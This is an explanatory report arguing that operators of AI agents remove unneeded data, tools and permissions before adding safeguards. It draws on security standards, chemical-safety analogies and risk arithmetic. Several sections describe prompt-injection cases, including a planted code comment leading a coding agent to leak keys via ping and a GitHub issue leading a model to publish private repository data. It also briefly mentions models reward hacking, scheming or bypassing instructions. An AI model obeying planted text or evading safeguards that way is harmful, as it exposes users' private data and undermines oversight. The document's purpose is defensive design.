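# Data minimisation and permission reduction as the first control for AI systems

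## Data, tools, permissions and the safeguards around them

Data minimisation and permission reduction both limit what an AI system can reach. Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and showing to the system only the data its purpose needs. Permission reduction means removing the tools and rights the system's task does not need, and enforcing this outside the AI model so that the model cannot use them whatever text it generates. Security engineers and privacy lawyers have worked with both ideas for decades. They matter more for AI now that language models not only write text for people to read but also search mailboxes, edit files, query databases and run code.

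An organisation that deploys such a system can also keep the access and add safeguards, such as a prompt that asks the user to approve each deletion or a filter that screens incoming text. Under the rule this report examines, the organisation first removes the access a task does not need, then adds safeguards around the access that remains.

### From request to effect

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that involves nearly all the parts of an agent system, in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file.

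The user must first link the assistant to a mail account. This standing link is called a connector, and large mail services commonly set it up through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another service without receiving the user's password. The mail service shows a consent screen listing the actions the application requests, such as reading or sending messages. Each entry is called a scope. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use the permissions attached to it. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource. Users typically consent once, before they have a particular task in mind, and that consent covers every later task until it expires or somebody revokes it.

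The errand itself runs in a loop, which Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe in much the same terms:

1. The host, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the user's request, the developer's instructions and a list of tool definitions. Each definition gives a tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
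2. The model generates a structured call, a short piece of text that names the mail-search tool and supplies search terms. Nothing has yet happened in the mailbox.
3. The host executes the call. It attaches the token to a request to the mail service, which checks the token's scope and returns the matching messages.
4. The host adds those messages to the model's input.
5. The model generates a summary and a further call, this time to the file-writing tool. The host writes the file, and that is the effect.

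Data therefore enters the model twice, first with the request and then with the search results. The search results are less predictable because they contain whatever the senders wrote. The host uses the token only when it contacts the mail service, and in a well-built system the model never receives the token.

Many products now connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A developer who wants to offer mail search to AI products writes an MCP server, a program that lists its tools and carries out calls to them, and any host that supports the protocol can use it. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories by February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. Ready-made servers can make access harder to limit because they often include more tools than the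 task requires.

A tool list can also understate what an agent can do. An agent whose only tool runs commands on a computer can delete files, contact other machines, and read a token left in a settings file and use it elsewhere. Its effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through credentials it can find. Holding a credential also doesn't mean that the agent is authorised to perform a given act. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may present a valid token for a request that nobody delegated to it.

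### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a phishing email whose text causes a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. The sender needs no password or access to the agent, because the agent already reads incoming mail.

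The problem is hard to fix cleanly because users often want an agent to take up new instructions partway through a task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising a software issue, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. Tool documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. Useful instructions differ from hostile ones in their source and in how far they change the task, but current agents have poor information about the source of the text they read.

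It is harder to establish how often this happens outside the laboratory. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if practitioners overrated the threat.

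*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described a closely related failure long before language models. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it the right to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to put its debugging output in a file and gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the output replaced the billing records.

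The compiler had authority from two sources, its home directory licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy blamed this rather than the code that wrote the output. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses in this way.

Narrower permissions would have helped only partly. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, it could not have destroyed the billing records, but the same trick would still have worked on the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies one file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and would have had none for the billing records.

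Agents are deputies of the same kind. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so it can install security patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of this pattern, in which the agent follows instructions in an email using the authority of the user who asked for a summary.

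### Least privilege and data minimisation

The usual source for the principle of least privilege is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It held that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer had listed design principles the year before, based on work on Multics, an early multi-user system. The tutorial's glossary explains a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Least privilege depends on this distinction, because a system that cannot grant reading without writing cannot limit a program to reading when that is all it needs.

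A program or person is over-privileged when it holds or uses more access than the task needs. A developer can work out a phone app's necessary permissions in advance, since the app does a fixed set of things. An agent gets its task from the user's instructions, so the permissions it needs change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything in GitLab.

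Data minimisation comes from data protection law. The Council of Europe's 1981 convention required personal data to be relevant and not excessive for its purpose, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now limits it to what is necessary. These laws protect the people the data describes. In AI security, the principle also covers information that is not about a person, such as source code, contract terms or passwords.

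### Cutting data, tools or permissions

An operator, meaning whoever configures and deploys the system, can make three separate cuts, and each leaves something behind that the others would catch. For the email assistant they might look like this:

| Cut | In the email assistant | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The host passes on only the messages that match the search, without attachments | The tools and the token still reach the rest of the mailbox |
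| Tools | The host offers mail search and file writing, with no tool for sending or deleting | The token may still permit sending, for any program that gets hold of it |
| Permissions | The user grants a read-only scope | The assistant can still read every message |

Data minimisation and permission reduction overlap, since an agent that loses permission to read a folder also loses access to the data in it. But a lot of data reaches a model without the agent needing any permission, such as a contract that a user pastes in or a customer's record that a developer writes into the system prompt, and only data minimisation can reduce it.

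The most widely used classification, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, uses slightly different categories. It defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damaging actions, and lists three causes. Excessive functionality means the application has tools, or functions within tools, that it does not need, such as a document reader that can also delete, or a plugin that a team abandoned during development but forgot to disconnect. Excessive permissions means the tools have more rights than they need in the systems they connect to. OWASP's example is a tool for reading a database that logs in with an identity that can also change and delete records. Excessive autonomy means high-impact actions go ahead without independent verification.

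OWASP describes a mail assistant, much like the one above, whose plugin can send messages as well as read them. A hostile email tricks the assistant into forwarding sensitive information to an attacker. The developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail, request a read-only OAuth scope, or require the user to review each draft and press send. OWASP joins these options with "and/or", but they are not interchangeable. The read-only scope would hold even if the developer later swapped in a plugin with a send function, because the mail service would refuse the request. Manual review leaves the plugin able to send and relies on a person noticing what is wrong with a draft, so it is a safeguard rather than a reduction in what the assistant can do. Data is not among the three causes; OWASP lists the disclosure of sensitive information as a separate risk.

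Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's August 2026 list, with the same three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP (2026) announced that contributors had tested expert opinion for the new edition against thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called excessive agency the risk on which experts and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity supports the project and sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

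These cuts differ from telling the model not to use a tool. An instruction such as "never send email" is only part of the model's input, and the model may follow other text instead, including text planted by an attacker. Even if the model is trained to obey, the guarantee remains what Christodorescu and colleagues call conditional and statistical, because it holds with some probability that depends on the input and the context. They imagine a model that correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, and observe that attackers can exploit the other 1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a hundred tries would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives,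 which can happen without an attacker.

Removing a capability takes effect outside the model. If the host has no send function, a call to one fails, however persuasive the email that prompted it. If the token lacks the scope for sending, the mail service rejects the request even when the host makes a mistake. OWASP therefore recommends that the systems behind the tools decide what to allow, and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to app makers, also advises against relying on the model for that decision. Hiding a tool's description from the model does not remove the tool if the host would still execute a call to it. The operator also needs to know the other routes to the same action, because withdrawing the send function achieves little if the agent can run arbitrary commands and find a mail token on the disk.

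### Compensating controls

In security standards, a compensating control is a substitute for another control. The US standards institute, NIST, sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies in *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, which allows a compensating control in place of a baseline control that an organisation has had to drop. The substitute should give equivalent or comparable protection, and the organisation has to explain why it could not implement the original. Acceptable reasons include technical infeasibility, harm to the organisation's mission, and poor cost-effectiveness.

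The card payment industry is stricter. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) permits compensating controls only when a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents a business from meeting a requirement. The substitute must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, go beyond what the standard already demands for the same item, and satisfy an assessor every year. In *All About INFI*, a set of slides on the standard, the Council's O'Connor and Bloomfield say that convenience to please customers does not count as a constraint and that poor planning is not an excuse. One of the standard's examples is a flaw that the vendor has not yet issued a fix for. The substitute combines monitoring with network segmentation and a limit on which devices can reach the flawed component, so reducing access can be the compensating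 control when a different safeguard is missing.

For AI agents, a wider meaning of "compensating control" is more useful. From here on, the term means any safeguard around access the operator retains, such as approval, filtering, monitoring or rollback (undoing an action afterwards), whether or not anyone has shown that the access is necessary. For example, operators commonly put an approval prompt in front of a delete tool that no task requires. The prompt is a compensating control in this wider sense, but under the payment industry's test it could not replace least privilege, because no constraint prevents the operator from removing the tool.

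## The argument for removing access before guarding it

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent does damage through access that other systems honour, such as a mail service that accepts its token.
2. Once the operator removes some of that access, nothing that goes wrong with the agent can put it to use.
3. A safeguard around access that the operator keeps has to work every time something goes wrong.
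4. Agents hold some access that their tasks never call for, so removing it costs little.

If all four hold, an operator should remove the unneeded access first and then put safeguards around the rest. The argument does not cover harm a model can do with words alone, such as bad medical advice, because that harm involves no tool or permission. The argument is stronger the more unused access agents hold, and how much they hold is an empirical question.

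### Errors, attacks, stolen tokens and misaligned models

Removing access works against failures with different causes. The first purpose Saltzer and Schroeder gave for least privilege was to limit the damage from an accident or error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can go wrong without any attacker, for example by misunderstanding the task, retrying an unsafe call or constructing an unexpected argument. The blast radius of such a mistake is the set of resources and effects it can reach without further authorisation. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) recommends least privilege to limit this damage, because agents that browse, read files and call tools often continue for many steps without asking the user again.

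In a prompt injection, an attacker chooses what the AI system does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Filters and training reduce the risk, but David C expects some of it to remain, and advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of the system's tools. Removing a dangerous tool reduces the harm an attacker could do in that case.

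A thief with the agent's token can send requests straight to the mail service, bypassing the agent's input filter and approval prompts. The damage then depends on the token's scope and on how quickly someone revokes it.

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its operator does not share, might deliberately work around a safeguard. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that agents may try to evade a security policy because of reward hacking, a tendency to score well in ways their designers did not intend. Training can reduce such behaviour without eliminating it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of such goals, from over 10% to under 1%. If the host has no payment function, a model that still schemes cannot use one to move money.

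Most safeguards suit some causes of harm better than others. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions won't help when an agent misreads the user's request. A safeguard also has to cover every route to the same harm. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly let the network command ping run without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack that used this gap. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and include them in the address it gave to ping. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. If the agent had been unable to read the settings file, it could not have sent those keys with ping or any other command.

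Removing access has limits even when software outside the model enforces it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes withholding dangerous tools until a task needs them and someone has authorised them, but notes that this does nothing about the tools that remain available. After authorisation, an agent can still misuse a dangerous tool or give it the wrong arguments.

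The software that enforces a permission can fail too. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all found ways to gain unauthorised access to information. Withdrawing a permission is therefore strong protection, but it still depends on the code that checks permissions. Data that an organisation never collected is safer still, because no flaw in an access check can expose it.

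### Repeated attempts

The earlier figure of 63% for a hundred tries against a 99% safeguard comes from a general formula. If a filter stops each attack with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *q*ⁿ. For a filter that stops 99% of attacks and an attacker who tries 200 times, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The attacker reaches an even chance of success after 69 tries. A filter that stops 99.9% of attacks lowers the risk over 200 tries to about 18%, but the attacker still reaches an even chance after 693. To keep the risk over 200 tries down to 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.97% of attacks. An agent that reads a public mailbox could receive 200 hostile messages in an afternoon, at almost no cost to the sender.

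Independence here means that the result of one attempt gives no information about the result of the next. Several things break that assumption, and they don't all push the same way:

- If an attacker sends the same text 200 times to a filter that always gives the same verdict on it, the 200 attempts amount to one, and the chance of success stays at 1%.
- If the attacker learns from each refusal, the chance rises from one attempt to the next. David C expects attackers to need to hone their attacks in this way.
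- The defender can learn as well. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack at an early stage. An operator who shuts the attacker out after ten failures holds the overall risk to just under 10%, unless the attacker returns under another name.
- The 1% may come from one style of attack that always works. Anyone who finds it then gets through every time, and everyone else fails every time.

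If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes in 200 attempts is two, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence changes how the successes cluster. With a shared blind spot, most operators would see no breach and a few would see many, so a year without a breach is weak evidence that a filter works. The 87% chance of at least one success, which assumes independence, illustrates how small failure rates accumulate but is not a reliable forecast for any particular system.

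Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the work factor, an idea from physical security that compares the resources needed to defeat a mechanism with those the attacker has. The 456,976 possible four-letter passwords may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tests a million a second would exhaust them in under half a second. They added that the work factor can't be calculated for many protection mechanisms, because systematic trying won't defeat them. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or find an error in the implementation. A filter is more like the password, since an attacker can keep trying new phrasings. Withdrawing a permission usually gives protection that repeated attempts can't defeat. For example, a mail service that receives 200 requests to send from a read-only token should refuse all 200.

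The same arithmetic can favour safeguards when operators combine them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that several imperfect safeguards together can be much stronger than any one alone. If a second filter also stops 99% of attacks and fails independently of the first, only one attack in 10,000 passes both, and the risk of at least one success in 200 tries falls to about 2%. Two filters trained on similar examples will probably miss similar attacks, so the real gain could be much smaller.

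### An expected-loss example

The comparison depends on both how often a safeguard fails and what the agent can reach when it does. Expected loss combines the two by multiplying the probability of a failure by the damage it would do.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of a failure in which it misuses everything it can reach. It needs access to one item for its task, and misuse of that item would cost 10 units of money. It can also reach two items it does not need, whose misuse would cost 500 and 2,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × (10 + 500 + 2,000), or 25.1 a year. A safeguard that stops 90% of failures reduces this to 2.51. Removing access to the two unneeded items instead reduces it to 0.1, and doing both reduces it to 0.01.

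Now suppose the task needs the 2,000 item, so the operator can remove only the other two:

| Choice | Yearly loss if the task needs the 10 item | Yearly loss if the task needs the 2,000 item |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Add a safeguard that stops 90% of failures | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Remove the unneeded items | 0.1 | 20 |
| Do both | 0.01 | 2 |

The safeguard performs equally well in both cases, while removal goes from being 25 times better than the safeguard to about eight times worse. In general, let *N* be the possible loss on needed access, *U* the possible loss on unneeded access and *s* the share of failures that the safeguard stops. Removal alone leaves less risk than the safeguard alone when

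*N* / (*N* + *U*) < 1 − *s*

Removing unneeded access reduces the possible loss more than the safeguard does only if the access the task needs accounts for a smaller share of that loss than the share of failures the safeguard misses. The safeguard in the example misses 10% of failures. Removal is therefore better in the first case, where the needed item accounts for 0.4% of the possible loss, and the safeguard is better in the second, where it accounts for 80%.

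Many agents need access to something valuable. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload finished software to a server. An access rule can only allow or refuse the key, and here it has to allow it. The operator then needs a second control that lets the agent present the key only to that server.

An operator who does both ends up with the same expected loss in either order, because the calculation multiplies the two effects, so the example alone doesn't show that removal should come first. A better reason for that order is that nobody knows the safeguard's 90% very precisely. If the safeguard stops only 50% of failures, an operator who relies on it alone has an expected loss of 12.55 instead of 2.51. For an operator who has also removed the unneeded items, the expected loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.05. Removal also limits the loss in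 the worst year. A failure that gets past the safeguard can still cause a loss of 2,510 if nothing has been removed, but no more than 10 after removal.

These figures assume that one failure exposes every item at once, that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each item, and that giving up an unneeded item has no drawback.

### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Chemical engineers have faced the same choice for half a century. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) recounts that Kletz challenged the practice of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material, and urged engineers to eliminate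 hazards where they could instead of relying on systems and procedures to manage them.

Engineers now call this inherently safer design. It has four strategies: substitute a less hazardous material, minimise the quantity, moderate the conditions, and simplify the plant. Each has a rough counterpart for an agent. An operator can substitute a read-only tool for one that also writes, give the agent fewer records, mask the names in them, and shorten the tool list.

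The standard example is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a storage tank released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. Hoff (2023), in *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects*, gives estimates of between 4,000 and 20,000 deaths. The chemical was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and consumed in another. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* argues that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, compared with about a hundred tons from the tank. Hoff notes that several of the plant's safety devices failed to limit the release. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, observes that process accidents normally involve the failure of several barriers, which is a reason to doubt that layers of protection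 fail independently.

Safety engineers have turned this preference into a general order known as the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US institute for workplace safety research, ranks five kinds of action:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Substitute something safer.
3. Add engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation.
4. Add administrative controls, such as training and job rotation.
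5. Give workers protective equipment.

The higher levels are more effective because they depend less on what people do each day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies a shorter version of the hierarchy, taken from an international standard, to advanced AI models. This version starts with inherently safe design, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. Even well-designed guards can fail, and people may ignore the information. The paper does not cover security, but the order applies fairly well to agents. An operator would first remove access, then add filters and approval steps, and rely least on instructions in the prompt.

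According to the National Research Council, any kind of control can make the worst accident less likely, but a smaller inventory can also put an absolute limit on its size. In the example above, that limit is the worst-case loss, which falls from 2,510 to 10.

Chemical engineers have pointed out several limits to the analogy. In a 1978 passage quoted in Hendershot's *Inherently Safer Design* (AIChE, 2012), Kletz accepts that some plants need large stocks of hazardous material and that good design can keep them under control. He asks only that engineers "make a low inventory one of our aims". Hendershot adds that the dangerous property of a material is sometimes the useful one. Petrol, for example, has to burn, and an assistant whose job is to send email has to be able to send it. The National Research Council also warns that a process can be safer with respect to one hazard but more dangerous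 with respect to another, so a plant still needs its other controls.

Withdrawing a permission is also less final than emptying a tank, because the mail service still has to check the token on every request. That makes the withdrawal look more like an active safety system than the absence of a hazard. Hendershot thinks such classifications are unimportant as long as the design is appropriate. For an agent, though, the difference affects how far an operator can trust the withdrawal, because the agent might get around it with another credential. But barriers are under more pressure in security than in a chemical plant, because attackers look for the weakest one, and this strengthens the case for having less to protect.

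Process safety also has no figure for how much better it is to remove a hazard than to guard against it. The National Research Council found no consensus on how to measure inherent safety, so the ranking seems to rest more on engineering judgement than on measured comparisons. It is still a sensible order in which to consider the options for AI systems.

### Objections

The most common complaint is that an agent with less access is less useful. David C recommends a rule, taken from an exchange on social media, that a model processing material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Milder limits also have drawbacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites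 one practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments, in which narrow permissions left agents making decisions from partial information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. Iyer and Babu tested a gate that reveals dangerous tools only after authorisation. It blocked half of the simulated tasks that needed such a tool at one poorly chosen setting, but none at a better setting.

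Removing access that a task never uses still makes sense, but these objections show that operators can misjudge which access a task needs, and that a lot of access is neither essential nor useless. The expected-loss example can help with these middle cases. The 500 item adds 5 a year to the expected loss without a safeguard, and 0.5 with one that stops 90% of failures. If the 90% figure is reliable and access to the item saves the operator work worth more than 0.5 a year, it makes more sense to keep the access and guard it. The complaint about partial information concerns reading, and an operator can often let an agent read more without letting it change more. Surapani and colleagues argue that a test of any least-privilege mechanism should count wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks the mechanism prevents.

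Operators also grant broad access because they cannot predict what an agent will need next month. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default and granting it where there is a reason. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon notices. A system that allows everything except listed exclusions tends to fail by allowing too much, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Operators can therefore start with narrow access and add more when it is needed, even partway through a task.

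This answer is weaker for agents than it was for the programs of 1975. A program that could not open a file usually stopped, whereas an agent that cannot see a document may write a confident answer without it. The host should at least return an explicit refusal, so that a blocked search does not look like an empty one. Discarding data is also harder to reverse than removing a permission, because an administrator can restore a permission in minutes but nobody can recover records the organisation never kept. Uncertainty about the future is therefore a better reason to retain some data where the agent cannot reach it than to leave the agent with permissions it may never use.

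Cutting an agent's access may also move the work to somebody with wider access. The National Research Council describes a similar problem at chemical plants, where installing a smaller storage tank may mean switching from rail deliveries to trucks. Trucks carry about a tenth as much, and the extra trips could increase the overall risk. The council also reports that regulatory bodies have tended to conclude that inherently safer design shifts risk instead of preventing it. If an organisation stops an agent from deleting old accounts, it may hand the job to an administrator who can delete anything, or its staff may paste customer records into another AI product.

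The reply is to count the risk across the whole organisation. Suppose that removing the agent's access to two unneeded items means creating an administrator account that can reach all three, with a 0.2% yearly chance of misuse. That account adds 5.02 to the expected loss, bringing the total to 5.12, about twice what would remain with the safeguard alone. If the work has to continue, a narrow tool that deletes only accounts already marked as closed may be safer than either the broad agent or the administrator. Strictly speaking, the agent's access was needed in this case, because somebody still had to do the task.

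The last objection is to removing data. A lender that has deleted every record of its applicants' sex cannot easily check whether its system rejects women more often than men. Removing data can also introduce bias. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists filtering errors and cultural bias among the difficulties of filtering training data. Investigators also need records, and David C advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs.

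Data minimisation allows an organisation to keep the data it needs to test for bias or investigate a breach, because these are purposes in their own right. The agent usually doesn't need that data, so the lender can keep applicants' sex in a separate table that only its auditors can open, and the host can write its logs to a store that the agent can neither read nor alter. Surapani and colleagues include preserving audit records among their criteria for judging least privilege. A full log copies whatever the agent has read and can become the most sensitive data in the system, so the organisation also has to limit who can open it and how long to keep it.

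## How minimum access is defined

Somebody has to identify unneeded access before an operator can remove it. Software can compare two lists of permissions, but it can't compare a list with the phrase "no more than the task needs". *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) addresses this by representing each permission as a pair of one operation and one resource. Once somebody has listed the pairs a task needs, any other pairs in the agent's effective authority are excess.

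The pairs a task needs are often hard to list because the task arrives as an ordinary sentence. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "triage these tickets", which states a goal and leaves the model to infer the operations. The request lacks an authorization envelope, their term for a checkable statement of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation that a task allows. OAuth scopes provide only part of this. A scope such as `files.read` does not specify which documents the task concerns or when the task ends.

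### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege for agents at five levels: the tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool call, the arguments of the call, the data it returns, and the authority an agent passes to other agents.

The simplest way to define minimum access is to limit which tools an agent can see. GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, runs an MCP server that groups its tools into sets. An agent that needed one tool to read files and another to read pull requests (proposed changes to a project) had to load two sets containing 27 tools in total. GitHub (2025) added a setting that loads individual tools by name, mainly to reduce the space that tool descriptions take up in the model's input. Loading three to ten of the most used tools cut that space by roughly 60–90% compared with the default sets. However, every tool on a short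 list is still available for the whole task, even during steps that don't need it.

For each tool call, the system checks whether the current step needs the tool. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a two-step plan in which an agent calculates a total and then emails it. During the calculation, the agent should have access only to the calculator, so that planted text cannot make it send an email. The email tool becomes available in the next step, when an attacker who has corrupted the earlier result may still get false text into the message.

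Arguments are the inputs to a call, such as a recipient, a file path or an amount of money. An email tool that can send to only one address gives an agent much less power than one that can send to anybody, even if both have the same name on the tool list. The usual OAuth scope for sending mail does not restrict recipients, so other software has to check the address before the message is sent.

A necessary call with the right arguments can still return more data than the task needs. The host can remove sensitive fields before the model receives the result. GitHub's server also has a lockdown mode, which withholds material written in public projects by people who don't have permission to change the code. The tool for reading issues (bug reports or requests) returns an error if such a person wrote the issue, and the tool for reading comments leaves out theirs. This is meant to keep hostile instructions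 away from the model. It would suit an agent that works on the team's own reports, but not one that sorts bug reports submitted by the public.

The last level concerns sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. A sub-agent should receive only the authority its part requires, and never more than the agent that started it has. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure in which a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment service carries it out because the credential is valid. One remedy is the macaroon, a token to which an agent can add restrictions, such as an expiry time or a maximum number of uses, before handing it on. The service that receives the token must be able to interpret those restrictions, and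 services do not yet share a vocabulary for them.

Research systems such as Progent and AgenTRIM already enforce limits at some of these levels while an agent runs.

### Two tools out of forty

In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The user has connected the assistant with a classic personal access token that has the `repo` scope. With that token the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in all the repositories open to the user. The task needs two read-only tools in one repository.

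The same paper later gives the example of a user with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If all 40 tools worked in all 50 repositories, the assistant would have about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, including 800 that could change something, but it would need only two of these combinations.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed what an attacker could do with this excess. The security company used a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue in a public repository, so the researchers filed one containing a prompt injection. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a pull request in the public one. The leaked data included the user's salary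 and plans to move to South America.

The demonstration shows that the attack could work against a leading model of the time, but not how often it would succeed. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, although Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call. None of the tools was malicious, and Invariant Labs attributes the leak to the design of the agent system as a whole, which GitHub could not fix by changing its server code.

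A narrower token would have stopped the leak. More than two years before the demonstration, GitHub (2022) had introduced fine-grained tokens, which users can restrict to chosen repositories and permissions. With a token that allowed only reading in the Pacman repository, the model could still have tried to follow the planted instruction, but GitHub would have refused its requests to read the private repositories and create a pull request.

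GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists several things that fine-grained tokens cannot yet do, including contributing to a public repository where the user is not a member. A volunteer who wants an agent to submit changes to someone else's project with a personal token therefore has to use a classic one, which also gives the agent access to the volunteer's own private repositories. The smallest permission available is then much larger than the task needs. Fine-grained tokens also always allow reading of every public repository, which exposes no secrets but lets the agent fetch text written by strangers.

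The number of visible tools is a poor guide to how much access an AI system has. GitHub (2026) explains that its server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't permit, but shows all tools for a fine-grained token and relies on GitHub's API to refuse forbidden calls. An auditor who only counted tools might conclude that the fine-grained token grants broader access.

### Combinations of permissions

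Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", observes that the GitHub server supplied all three: access to private data through private repositories, exposure to untrusted content through public issues, and external communication through pull requests. Users can also create this combination themselves by connecting tools from different developers, none of whom controls the whole set. Even a request to load an image counts as external communication, because its address can carry stolen data.

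Reviewing each permission separately can miss this danger, so a definition of minimum access also needs rules about combinations of permissions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into such a rule. Within one session, an agent may do no more than two of the following: process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent keeps that access under a compensating control, which is either human approval of its actions or another reliable way to check them.

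Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that reads incoming mail, draws on the user's inbox and sends replies. The developer could let it process mail only from trusted senders, run it without any sensitive data, or restrict what it sends by allowing only trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. A bot without access to the real inbox would be of little use for managing it, so the practical choice is probably between limiting whose mail the bot processes and limiting what it can send.

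An agent can also swap one property for another during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems. It then makes a one-way switch that gives it access to those systems and disables communication. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

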